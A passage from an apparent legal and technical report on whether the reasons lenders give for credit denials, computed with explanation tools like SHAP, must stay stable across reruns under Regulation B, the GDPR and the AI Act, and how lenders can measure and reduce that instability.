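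They also suggest avoiding the problem by giving each person several routes at once. An applicant who earns $59,000 and owes $11,000 would hear about both income and debt, so the advice would change by one item at a time along the line. But this makes the list longer, and the CFPB already considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a similar trade-off when language models explained why they had denied a request. Asking the models what the person would need to change barely improved the advice. The advice did improve when they were asked to name every rule, but the small open models then cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and ten of the 11 became less precise.

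### Stating the range over which advice holds

Günther and colleagues propose that a lender send each counterfactual with an "explanation card" that states when the advice works. In their example, a 32-year-old applicant has $4,000 in the bank, needs $14,000 for approval, and can save $5,000 a year, so they will be 34 when they have the money. The applicant has to assume that the advice will still hold at that age and that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt. With some models, either assumption could be wrong. The applicant has no way to check, but the lender can by running the model.

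Their sample card explains a denial by a decision tree trained on a version of the German data. Its advice is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutsche Marks. This advice holds for any amount above 100 marks, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependents might. According to the card, similar applicants would get the same advice if they are under 26.5 years old and have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

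Barocas and colleagues found that ordinary explanations leave out information like the warning about the checking account. A card can also reveal bad advice. If it showed an approved range of only 65.1 to 67.7 percent utilization, the applicant would see how easily they could miss it.

It is less certain how well the cards would work at a real lender. A single decision tree divides applicants into simple ranges that software can read directly, but a boosted model with thousands of trees may have no simple range to report. The sample card describes the current model and does not cover its replacement. Günther and colleagues have not tested whether applicants understand the cards and leave that to future studies. They suggest that cards could help companies meet the AI Act's explanation duties. A card would also fit the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

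### True reasons that nobody can change

Cheon and colleagues go further and propose choosing the reasons by responsiveness. Their method lists only features that could lead to approval if changed on their own. If no change would help, they suggest that the company withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator, because a list of reasons might lead the applicant to attempt something impossible.

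A US lender couldn't replace its notices with such lists. Regulation B gives every rejected applicant a right to the principal reasons, even those who have no way to get approved. Under the home equity XGBoost model, more than half of rejected applicants would be in that position. The features that are easiest to act on may also have contributed little to the denial, and a lender that named them instead of the main factors would omit a principal reason.

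Barocas and colleagues give a deeper reason for stating factors that the applicant can't change. They distinguish advice about what to do next from a justification of the lender's decision, and they argue that respect for applicants includes telling them what the lender held against them. On that view, the factors that are hardest to change may be the ones a notice should name. Their most serious example is a model that bases a denial largely on race. Using a counterfactual built from the easiest changes, the lender might tell the applicant to pay off a card. That could be sound advice, but it would hide the discrimination and suggest that the applicant could have controlled the outcome.

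A past bankruptcy is a more ordinary case, and Regulation B's sample form lists it as a reason a lender can give. The applicant can't undo a bankruptcy, but knowing the reason is still useful. They can check that the record is theirs, look for a lender with a different policy, and avoid spending money on changes that won't help. In the legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote, Congress expected rejected applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", and applicants can learn this from a true reason even if they can't change it. A lender that wants to help people reapply can add a counterfactual to the notice, as long as it keeps that advice separate from the reasons for the denial.

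## Would unstable reasons break the law?

No US or EU rule on credit denials explicitly requires a lender's reasons to be stable. Regulation B requires specific and accurate reasons, the FCRA requires key factors in order of importance, and the GDPR requires an intelligible account of how the company used a person's data. But a lender whose reasons change from one run to the next may be unable to show that they are accurate, so unstable reasons can still lead to a violation, depending largely on why they changed.

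### Two readings of the accuracy duty

Suppose a lender reports three reasons for denying the hypothetical applicant credit, then runs its software on the same file again and gets "recent applications" in place of "short credit history."

The applicant's lawyer could argue that at least one of the two lists is unlawful. If recent applications were a principal reason, the first list violated comment 4 by omitting them. If they weren't, the second list included a factor that was not a principal reason. The lender can't tell which list is wrong, because its only evidence for each is the run that produced it. It therefore never established that the reasons it sent were the principal ones. This argument uses the rerun as evidence about accuracy, so it doesn't depend on a legal duty to give stable reasons.

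The lender could reply that the law accepts more than one list. Comment 5 allows a comparison with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants, and on the earlier scorecard these gave different leading reasons for the same denial. If only one of the two lists could be lawful, Regulation B's own examples would contradict each other. The regulation also leaves "principal" undefined, and a short list may have to leave out a factor nearly equal to the last one included. Finally, comment 2 requires factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", and this lender scored both short credit history and recent applications.

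The lender's argument is convincing when two methods disagree, but much less so when two runs of one method disagree. Each of Regulation B's examples defines a quantity, such as how far the applicant fell short of people who narrowly passed, and that quantity has one value for a given applicant. Two runs of a sampling program estimate the same quantity, so if they disagree, at least one estimate is inaccurate. Shanklin and colleagues similarly distinguish between choosing what a test of an explanation should measure and making errors in measuring it. Regulation B gives lenders wide freedom to choose what to measure, but none of its comments on choosing reasons excuses measuring it badly.

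### Random sampling

Sampling noise is the hardest source of instability to defend. If short credit history ranks above recent applications only because of a random draw, that order doesn't come from the model or from any policy of the lender. A lender that follows one of Regulation B's examples literally on a scorecard avoids this problem because it calculates the comparison group's average once and reuses it.

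A court would probably overlook a swap between two factors at 0.13 and 0.12, since it is hard to call only one of them principal. The lender could also avoid the issue by listing both. It would have more trouble defending a change in the leading reason, which was common in some of Hwang and colleagues' reruns.

Comment 5 allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, which suggests a way to decide how much noise is too much. A lender that compares each applicant with 100 random people who narrowly passed is estimating a comparison with all of them. The lender could reasonably call the results similar if the full comparison would have changed 2 percent of its notices, but not if it would have changed 30 percent, and the regulation doesn't specify where the limit is.

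Fixing the random seed would take away the applicant's best evidence without improving the reasons. An examiner could still expose the instability by changing the seed.

### A different reference or method

A lender can defend its choice of reference if it chose it in advance and stayed close to the permitted methods. Regulation B doesn't expressly require lenders to choose in advance. But a lender that tries several references and then picks one for a particular applicant is in effect choosing the reasons, and it could easily leave out a principal reason.

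A lender is safer the closer it stays to Regulation B's examples. If it compares applicants with the average of everyone who scored at or just above the cutoff, it follows an official interpretation and can rely on ECOA's protection for lenders that do so in good faith. Comparing each applicant with the most similar passing applicants is riskier, because in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation that choice often changed the leading factor. A lender would struggle to call such results "substantially similar", even if it had good reasons to think the comparison was fairer. The very low-risk reference record in the Wells Fargo demonstration also differs from both examples, so a lender using it would need to compare the resulting reasons with those that one of the examples produces.

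Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for identifying the reasons for a denial, but that doesn't protect a lender whose method gets them wrong. LIME did little better than chance on complex models in Blattner and colleagues' tests, so a lender that used it on such a model couldn't defend its notices on that basis.

### Retraining

A lender that retrains its model between March and April can give the same person different reasons for a denial in each month without breaking the law, as long as each notice accurately states the reasons of the model that made that decision. If the March notice cites high card balances, an applicant who pays them down may feel cheated when the April notice cites a short credit history, but they would have no claim that either notice was inaccurate.

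Models that differ only in their random seed can also produce different reasons for a denial. This variation is acceptable, while sampling noise in the explanation software is not, because the randomness in training affected the model that scored the applicant and was therefore part of how the lender reached its decision. Sampling noise has no effect on the decision, so a reason that depends on that noise doesn't explain why the lender refused the loan.

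After retraining, a lender violates the law if it uses the new model to explain a decision made by the old one. This could happen if the lender computes reasons only on request. The reference group can also go out of date, so a lender that keeps its old group could be comparing applicants with some people it would now reject.

### Nearly identical applicants

If a $20 difference in card debt puts two declined applicants on opposite sides of a split in the model's trees, and the model therefore treats their utilization very differently, their notices may have to differ to be accurate. Software that removed this difference from the notices would give at least one applicant a less accurate explanation, and possibly an unlawful one.

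Any fault lies in the model. If a model uses an applicant's age to predict risk, Regulation B requires the lender to develop and validate it with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The regulation doesn't require a model to treat similar files similarly. Different reasons could still cause trouble for the lender in a discrimination case. If the two applicants were of different races, their lawyers might present the notices as evidence that the lender had made up its reasons, and the lender would need records showing where the model treated the two applicants differently.

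### The inadvertent-error defense

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, a lender doesn't violate Regulation B's notice rules if its failure to comply results from an inadvertent error, but it must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. The official comment lists clerical mistakes, calculation errors, computer malfunctions and printing errors as examples, and excludes errors of legal judgment.

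A lender could try to claim that sampling noise is a calculation error, but the CFPB's definition of an inadvertent error makes this difficult. The lender has to demonstrate that the error was unintentional and that it occurred despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors". Software that draws random samples and returns slightly different numbers each time is working as designed, and a lender that knows this and does nothing about it has no such procedures.

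Whether unstable reasons break the law depends partly on how easily the lender could have reduced the noise. Suppose sampling adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the invented applicant's contributions for short credit history (0.13) and recent applications (0.12). The software would then rank the two in the wrong order in about 24 percent of runs. With four times as many samples, the error rate would fall to about 8 percent. If the lender has ample time to run the extra samples before it sends the notice, it could hardly call using fewer a reasonable procedure.

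A lender that considered the noise and decided that the law allowed it would probably be making an error of legal judgment, which the defense doesn't cover. A lender that never reran the software probably couldn't use the defense either, because it has to show that it had procedures for avoiding errors.

The defense fits an unexpected failure better. For example, a software update might cut the number of samples from 10,000 to 100 and go unnoticed until the lender's monthly check. The lender would have a good case that the resulting errors were inadvertent, but it would have to recompute the reasons and send corrected notices to the people affected.

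### Records

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. The lender must keep these for 25 months after notifying the applicant for consumer credit, and 12 months for most business credit. The rule doesn't mention attribution values, reference groups or random seeds. A lender could argue that it computed the attribution after the decision, didn't use it to evaluate the application, and so needn't keep it. The lender's records would then not show how it arrived at the reasons it gave.

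Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, lenders with computerized systems don't have to keep a paper copy of each notice if they can "regenerate all pertinent information" in a timely manner. A lender can't rely on this if its software produces different reasons on each run or if it has deleted the model it used at the time, so it needs to save the reasons it gave.

The lender's records may also be gone before a dispute starts. Applicants have five years to sue, but the lender can normally delete its records after 25 months unless it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit. A lender sued three years after a denial may therefore have no records left to support an inadvertent-error defense, even if it complied with the retention rule.

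### What an applicant could win

An applicant who wins under ECOA can recover actual damages and reasonable attorney's fees, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 if the lender isn't a government body. The actual damages from one wrong reason could be hard to prove. The applicant might have to show that they spent money acting on that reason, or that the notice kept them from finding a mistake in their credit report that then led to another loan denial.

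A class action would suit this problem better, since the same software produces all of a lender's notices. But the law limits punitive damages in a class action to $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender worth $20 million would owe at most $200,000 in punitive damages, and the $500,000 maximum is a small sum for a large bank. A court order to change the software and recheck old notices could cost a lender more than these damages.

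Applicants would first have to find out that the reasons were unstable, but each normally sees only one notice, based on one run. Regulators can find out more easily because they can ask a lender to rerun its software on old files.

### What US regulators did in 2025

In 2025, two US authorities criticized how lenders selected their reasons for denying credit. Both objected to inaccurate reasons or a lack of checks on accuracy, and neither based its criticism on reasons that changed between runs.

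In January, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported on examinations of auto lenders whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, including in how they selected the reasons for score-based denials. They also had not validated that their selection process gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the CFPB was still reviewing. The CFPB uses the plural to protect lenders' identities, so the findings may concern only one company.

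The CFPB criticized the lenders for having no evidence that their notices were right, though it didn't report that any particular notice was wrong. This criticism is close to the applicant's argument about the two conflicting lists. A lender that got different leading reasons from each rerun could hardly claim to have validated its method. But these are examiners' findings, not a court ruling, and they rely partly on the two circulars that the CFPB withdrew four months later and partly on comment 2, which is still in force. The CFPB didn't say what a proper validation involves.

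In the second case, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations on July 10, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Most of the allegations concerned discrimination and other lending practices, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the terms, also covers Earnest's denial notices.

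When Earnest's employees declined an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the menu at times lacked factors the models scored, such as school rank and degree type, and that employees who couldn't find the real reason selected another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the applicant, without any insight into how it had reached that decision. In announcing the settlement, the Attorney General alleged that inaccurate notices had kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. Earnest denied all the allegations.

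Two employees guessing at a model's reasons could easily pick different ones, so this process was probably unstable as well as inaccurate. The Attorney General didn't make that argument. The closest allegation was that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes because individual underwriters had so much discretion. The Attorney General called that practice unfair or deceptive under state law, but the allegation concerned loan decisions made by people, and extending it to software that selects reasons would be a considerable stretch.

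Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting. It must also be able to validate the accuracy of each reason on every notice. That is stricter than what the CFPB asked of the auto lenders, because a lender whose method is right for 95 percent of applicants could still be unable to validate the reasons it sent to one of them. Earnest must also keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years, and list each model's parameters and the dates it was in use. These terms bind only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations.

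### Picking a convenient reason

If a lender's software can produce several plausible reasons for a denial, the lender could send the applicant whichever suits the lender best. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings for explanations. Everyone involved wants a correct explanation when developers are debugging a model, but a bank that has refused a loan and may face a challenge would rather give an explanation that the applicant can't contest.

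The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, model and reference data. Each choice can look perfectly reasonable to an outsider. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with small experiments:

- In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, they explained one person's result first against that person's own group and then against everyone. The change moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.
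- On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions. SHAP still explained the same prediction differently for the two models.
- On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.

They conclude that explanations computed after the fact can't serve the law's purposes when the two sides have opposing interests. An examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly for problems such as discrimination. They argue that if the law requires a strong form of explanation, lenders would have to use simple, interpretable models.

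Random sampling would give a dishonest lender an even easier option, which is to rerun the software until it produces the reason the lender wants. Suppose the lender wants to cite utilization, which is the leading reason in only 20 percent of runs. If it runs the software five times, it has a 67 percent chance of getting that result at least once, and the file would contain only the run it kept.

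Bordt and colleagues wrote mainly about EU law, and their argument applies only partly to Regulation B. Comment 5 limits the choice of reference, and a lender that deliberately left out a principal reason would violate comment 4. Bordt and colleagues also argue that no one can say which of two differing explanations is more correct, though Blattner and colleagues' tests did at least separate good tools from poor ones. But Regulation B doesn't require lenders to record their choices before they see the results, so an applicant would find it very hard to prove that a lender had picked a convenient reason.

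Their remedies have limits too. Testing the model directly doesn't help a rejected applicant, who has no access to it and must rely on the notice. Interpretable models, which the Earnest settlement requires, would remove only some of the lender's freedom, since the choice of benchmark matters even on a scorecard.

### The position in the EU

Two groups of researchers have derived stability requirements from EU law, but they disagree about what has to stay the same. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, conclude that the right to an explanation under the GDPR requires "consistency", meaning that the same input always gets the same explanation. They don't think it requires "continuity", where similar inputs get similar explanations. On this view, a lender in the EU would have to prevent an applicant's reasons from changing when the explanation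 is rerun, but it could give different reasons to two nearly identical applicants. Regulation B's accuracy duty leads to much the same result.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read the AI Act more strictly. They treat stability as mandatory under Articles 13, 14 and 86, though none of those articles mentions it. They define stability as giving similar explanations for similar cases, which Fresz and colleagues call continuity, but they depart from this definition when they score explanation methods from 1 to 5. LIME gets a 1 for stability because it is so sensitive to random sampling, and SHAP gets a 4 because its results are usually stable "for a fixed model and input". Both comments are about rerunning a method on the same case, so the scores are weak evidence of whether similar applicants would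 get similar explanations. For some models, a duty of continuity would also conflict with giving useful advice, as Fokkema and colleagues proved. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance.

If a provider builds the explanation software into its scoring system, a regulator could argue that the duty of consistent performance in Article 15 of the AI Act covers the explanations too. The argument is rather weak, because a system can score applicants consistently while its explanations vary.

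Article 13, which requires providers to describe their systems' limitations, is more promising. If a provider knows that its software changes the leading reason in one of every ten reruns, it would probably have to disclose this in the instructions. A lender that read the warning and did nothing would find it hard to claim ignorance.

Article 86 requires the lender's explanation to be "clear and meaningful", and an explanation that would have been different a minute later hardly meets that standard. Courts are unlikely to settle this soon, because the right to an explanation probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

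The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already requires a company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". Noise in the explanation software played no part in the decision, so a factor listed only because of a random draw doesn't meet that standard. After retraining its model, the company must still explain old decisions with the old model, so it needs to keep that model for as long as people might ask about those decisions.

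Applicants in the EU may also have a better chance of noticing unstable reasons. Someone whose loan application is automatically rejected could ask for an explanation under both the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. If the lender runs its software separately for each request, the applicant can compare the answers.

Changes between runs are less of a legal problem if the lender gives counterfactuals, as the CJEU suggested. One run might show that an applicant would be approved after paying off $2,000 of card debt, and another that they would be approved once their oldest account is three years old. Both can be true, and the lender can check each by running the model on the changed file. Two conflicting lists of principal reasons are harder to reconcile. However, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals for each person, so the lender could still choose the one that suits it best.

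It is hard to predict how judges would react to unstable reasons. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars to assess technical explanations of automated decisions. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand and poorly suited to exercising GDPR rights, though their opinions of the methods ranged from skeptical to optimistic. Some also had gaps in their knowledge of the explanations' technical properties. A judge with similar gaps may not think to ask whether running the method again would give the same reasons, unless the applicant presents two conflicting explanations.

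## How can a lender make its reasons stable and show that they are?

A lender first has to find out why its reasons change, because a remedy for one cause usually does not fix the others. For example, more computing reduces sampling noise, but the leading reason can still change if the lender picks a different comparison group.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What can still change the reasons |
|---|---|---|
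| Exact calculation | Noise from estimating Shapley values | Reference records drawn at random |
| Larger background, or averaging over runs | Chance in which records the software draws | The choice of reference group |
| Grouping related inputs before ranking | Swaps between near-duplicate inputs | The reference group and retraining |
| Written reference policy | Comparison groups that vary between applicants or over time | A change of policy |
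| Rule for near-ties | Swaps at the end of the list | Larger shifts among the leading reasons |
| Monotonic constraints | Reasons that reverse direction | The order of the reasons |
| Comparing reasons before and after retraining | Unnoticed effects of a new model | The new model, unless the lender revises it |

### Reducing sampling noise

For tree models, the simplest remedy is an exact calculation against a fixed reference group, which gives the same contributions on every run as long as the software doesn't change. FinRegLab warns that open-source tools depend on one another and on the operating system, so an update can shift a model's outputs. Some banks use containers, which package a program with the versions of the other software it needs. A lender that may have to reproduce an old notice should package its explanation software the same way.

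If exact calculation isn't practical, the lender can use more reference records or average several runs. When the reference records are drawn at random, the two methods have nearly the same effect, because a Shapley value computed against a group of records is the average of the values computed against each record. Averaging 16 runs of 100 records each therefore gives the same result as one run with all 1,600, provided each run covers every combination of applicant and reference values. Either method cuts the typical error to a quarter of that from a single run of 100 records.

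Using more records doesn't correct for a badly chosen comparison group. If a lender means to compare applicants with people who narrowly passed but draws its records from everyone who applied, a larger sample will only make the comparison with all applicants more precise.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A lender can also fix the random seed so that the software makes the same draws each time. The lender can then show years later that a notice came from its normal process. But the reason on the notice is as arbitrary as before. If seed 7 puts short credit history third and seed 8 puts recent applications third, nothing in the applicant's file or the model justifies choosing seed 7.

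A fixed seed can also turn random errors into a consistent one. If the software compares every applicant with the same 100 randomly drawn records, and those records include unusually few people with late payments, the software will tend to overstate the role of late payments in all of the lender's notices.

Setting a seed may not make the results repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that when Kernel SHAP ran only a sample of the mixtures, the seed meant to control that sample had no effect. A lender that relies on a seed should run the software twice with the same seed and check that the results match.

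### Rerunning one denial 20 times

To measure the noise, a lender can rerun the explanation of a denial with a new seed and newly drawn reference records each time. Suppose an applicant has five factors against them, and the notice has room for four. The lender reruns the explanation 20 times and counts how often each reason reaches the top four. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Reason | Runs in the top four | Average contribution |
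|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 20 | 0.420 |
| Utilization | 20 | 0.240 |
| Short credit history | 20 | 0.180 |
| Recent applications | 11 | 0.121 |
| Loan balances | 9 | 0.118 |

The first three reasons go on the notice. Recent applications reached the top four in 11 runs and loan balances in 9, but a majority vote would be a poor way to choose the fourth reason. Even if the two were equally likely to reach the top four, a split at least this uneven would occur 82 percent of the time.

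The contributions are more informative than the counts. Suppose the difference between the two factors' contributions has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs and averages 0.003 over 20 runs. The standard error of that average is about 0.0045, so the lender still can't tell which factor contributes more. The lender would need about 180 runs for a difference of 0.003 to reach two standard errors.

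That effort would hardly be worthwhile, because a difference of 0.003 is too small to make one factor a principal reason and the other not. The lender needs a rule for near-ties, written before it sees any results. For example, if the first factor left off the list is within 0.01 of the last one on it, the notice includes both. This applicant would get five reasons. The CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant, but it sets no limit, and leaving out a principal reason is the greater legal risk.

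A near-tie rule also has a cutoff, so a gap of 0.0099 adds a reason but a gap of 0.0101 doesn't. The margin should at least exceed the remaining noise, and 0.01 is just over two standard errors here. The lender also needs to limit the notice's length, since a file with many similar factors could otherwise produce a very long one.

If the reason that appeared in 11 runs had ranked first in those runs, adding a line to the notice wouldn't be enough. In that case, the lender should use more samples or an exact calculation before sending the notice.

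Twenty runs can reveal serious noise but can't rule out a modest amount. At the 95 percent confidence level, a reason that reaches the top four in all 20 could still drop out of about one run in seven. To validate its method, a lender should repeat the test on several hundred denials and report how many notices would have changed.

A method can also pass this test and still be wrong. The k-means backgrounds in Hwang and colleagues' experiments would do well on it, even though the top reasons they produced often differed from those based on the full data. The lender therefore needs to test accuracy separately.

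### FinRegLab's procedure for denial notices

FinRegLab's 2026 framework covers how to choose the reasons and how to test them. It draws mainly on large banks that build their own models, and the banks that took part don't necessarily endorse every practice in it. FinRegLab expects some variation even from the best explanation tools, and asks lenders to make their choices methodically and document them.

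While developing the model, the lender chooses an explanation method and a reference group, and assigns each input to a draft reason code. It then uses these to generate test notices for sample applicants. Finally, it reviews the notices with its legal or compliance staff and changes the model, the method or the codes if necessary.

The lender should write a reference policy in the first stage. The policy could require the software to compare every applicant with everyone who narrowly passed in the past year, and the lender to update that group every quarter. A written policy stops staff from picking a group after they have seen the reasons. Other groups are also reasonable, so the lender should record how many notices would change if it used the other comparison group that Regulation B gives as an example.

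FinRegLab suggests that lenders first group inputs that developers derived from the same source, such as the average, maximum and minimum card balance. Some lenders then look for correlated inputs, but only to prompt discussion. With very rare exceptions, each input should belong to only one reason.

FinRegLab's worked example shows what happens without grouping. An applicant's four largest contributions all come from late card payments: 0.2 each for bank cards and store cards in the last 30 days, and 0.15 each for the last 90 days. A four-reason notice would list four versions of the same problem. After grouping, the contributions are:

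| Reason | Total contribution |
|---|---|
| Recent late card payments | 0.7 |
| High utilization | 0.2 |
| Large unsecured debts | 0.1 |
| A bankruptcy in the last five years | 0.1 |

A swap between two of the late-payment inputs would no longer affect the notice. FinRegLab calculates these group totals by adding up the inputs' Shapley values, a method it considers valid. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that the sum can differ from the Shapley value calculated for the group as a whole. Adding the values is a defensible convention because it preserves the overall total, but a lender should check whether the two calculations would put different reasons on its notices.

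### Testing whether the reasons are accurate

FinRegLab also describes a test that changes the applicant's data. For each reason on a denied applicant's test notice, the lender picks one of its top applicants at random and copies that person's values for all the inputs under that reason into the denied applicant's file. It then rescores the file. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this with several top applicants and records the average improvement with a confidence interval.

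In the worked example, replacing the late-payment inputs with those of someone who had no late payments reduces the contribution of late payments from 0.7 to zero. Utilization then has the largest contribution, at 0.23. The file is less likely to contain impossible combinations because the lender replaces all the related inputs together with values from one real person.

The lender then does the same for reasons the notice left out. On average, correcting these should improve the score less than correcting the listed reasons. FinRegLab's check is useful for finding omitted reasons, but a correct Shapley ranking can fail it. In Shanklin and colleagues' example of a short history and high utilization, correcting a factor the notice left out would improve the score more than correcting either of the two it listed. A lender that gets this result should look for interactions between factors before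 concluding that the software is at fault.

FinRegLab calls the test imperfect for a related reason: a model may pick up the same risk through several inputs that the lender hasn't grouped. The test also doesn't measure stability, because it doesn't involve rerunning the explanation on an unchanged file. The closest thing to a stability test that FinRegLab describes is some lenders' practice of checking whether similar applicants get the same reasons for similar denials.

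A bank that buys its model from a vendor is still responsible for complying with the law, so it can't leave all this work to the vendor. FinRegLab advises banks to ask vendors how they validated their process for generating reasons and what results they got. Vendors vary widely in how much they will disclose, so it is better to ask before signing a contract.

### Comparing reasons before and after retraining

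Before a lender replaces its model, it can run the old and new versions on the same past applicants and compare the reasons for everyone both would decline. It should do this once with the old reference group of people who narrowly pass and once with the updated group. The first comparison shows the effect of the new model, and the second adds the effect of the new reference group.

The lender also needs to know how much the reasons change without retraining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading reason differs between the two models for 12 percent of applicants, and between two runs on the old model for 9 percent. Much of the apparent effect of retraining could then be sampling noise, which the lender should reduce before it investigates the model.

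To measure stability, a lender has to compare the reasons person by person. FinRegLab reports that some banks monitor how often each reason code appears overall, which can reveal a change in who is applying. That frequency is a poor measure of stability, however. When Sudjianto and Burakov changed the reference group in a simulation, the share of declined applicants whose leading factor was delinquency fell from 57 to 51 percent, and the share for revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent. The leading factor had changed for 32 percent of applicants, but most of those changes canceled out in the totals.

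High overall accuracy also doesn't show that a lender's reasons are stable. Sudjianto and Burakov's XGBoost model ranked applicants almost as well as the true risk formula did. But for declined applicants, its estimates of the log-odds were typically off by 0.23 to 0.30, which is large compared with the gap between many pairs of reasons.

FinRegLab reports that many banks allow a model to be refitted on newer data without the full validation they require for a new one. They often define a significant change by its effect on the model's outputs, so an update that barely changes the scores might not trigger a review even if it changes the reasons given to many applicants. A lender can prevent this by also requiring a review when an update changes the reasons.

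When a lender replaces its model, some changes in the reasons are unavoidable, because the notices have to reflect what the new model does. But if two candidate models are equally accurate and one changes far more reasons with no apparent benefit, the lender has a good argument for choosing the more stable one.

### What US bank regulators expect

The main US guidance on checking bank models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, issued the same guidance. FinRegLab's framework, dated the same month, still describes SR 11-7.

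The new guidance barely covers explanation methods. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound when the theory behind it is hard to evaluate. It doesn't mention denial notices or set a standard for the accuracy or stability of reasons.

Its general principles could still apply. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Software that estimates Shapley values from samples arguably fits that definition, while a table that matches inputs to reason codes probably doesn't. A bank that treated its explanation software as a model would have independent experts test it, document its limitations and monitor it in use. FinRegLab found that a few banks already review their choice of explanation tool this way.

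Banks do not have to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law, which would include inaccurate denial notices. The guidance also defines model risk more narrowly than the 2011 version did. It covers adverse *financial* consequences rather than adverse consequences in general, so harm to an applicant counts only if it costs the bank money.

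The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but a footnote (OCC, 2026) refers examiners to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agentic, meaning models that don't produce content such as text or act on their own. These include ordinary boosted trees. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one factor a bank may consider when it rates a system's risk, and the framework creates no new expectations for banks. A lender therefore has to look to Regulation B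 for a binding standard for its reasons.

### Monotonic constraints

A lender can also change the model itself. Many lenders already use monotonic constraints, which allow the score to move in only one direction as an input rises. These constraints prevent an input from counting against an applicant under one model and in their favor under the next. The order of the reasons can still change, because two models can both treat high utilization as a risk but weight it very differently.

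Monotonicity constraints appear to reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted-tree models with and without them on five public datasets, including German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and more than a million Lending Club loans. Koklev measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. On large datasets, constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2 percent. The largest drops, about 2.9 percent, occurred on smaller datasets where many inputs had constraints. A drop of that size would take an AUC of 0.800 to 0.777. Koklev didn't measure whether the reasons became more stable.

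Constraints don't suit every input. FinRegLab gives the example of total credit, where very little and a great deal can both be signs of risk. Constraining the relationship to one direction could worsen predictions for one of those groups. Some developers add a second input to capture the opposite trend, so that the lender can still tell applicants in the notice which problem they have.

### The dispute over readable models

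In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use interpretable models rather than try to explain black-box models, which are too complex to read directly. As Koklev summarizes her argument, a black box with an added explanation can mislead people. Rudin and colleagues have also reviewed cases in which interpretable models performed as well as or better than black boxes after developers built in knowledge of the field. The results on sampling noise support part of her argument, because a lender that can read each factor's contribution directly doesn't have to estimate it.

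The usual objection to simpler models is that complex ones predict better, so a lender that gives them up will approve more people who default and reject more who would have repaid. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites earlier research in which XGBoost and random forests consistently beat the other models tested. The best-known evidence is a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, report that methods combining many models had an AUC advantage of 0.03 to 0.05 in that comparison. Their own results on the Taiwanese card data imply a slightly larger gap, with about 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost.

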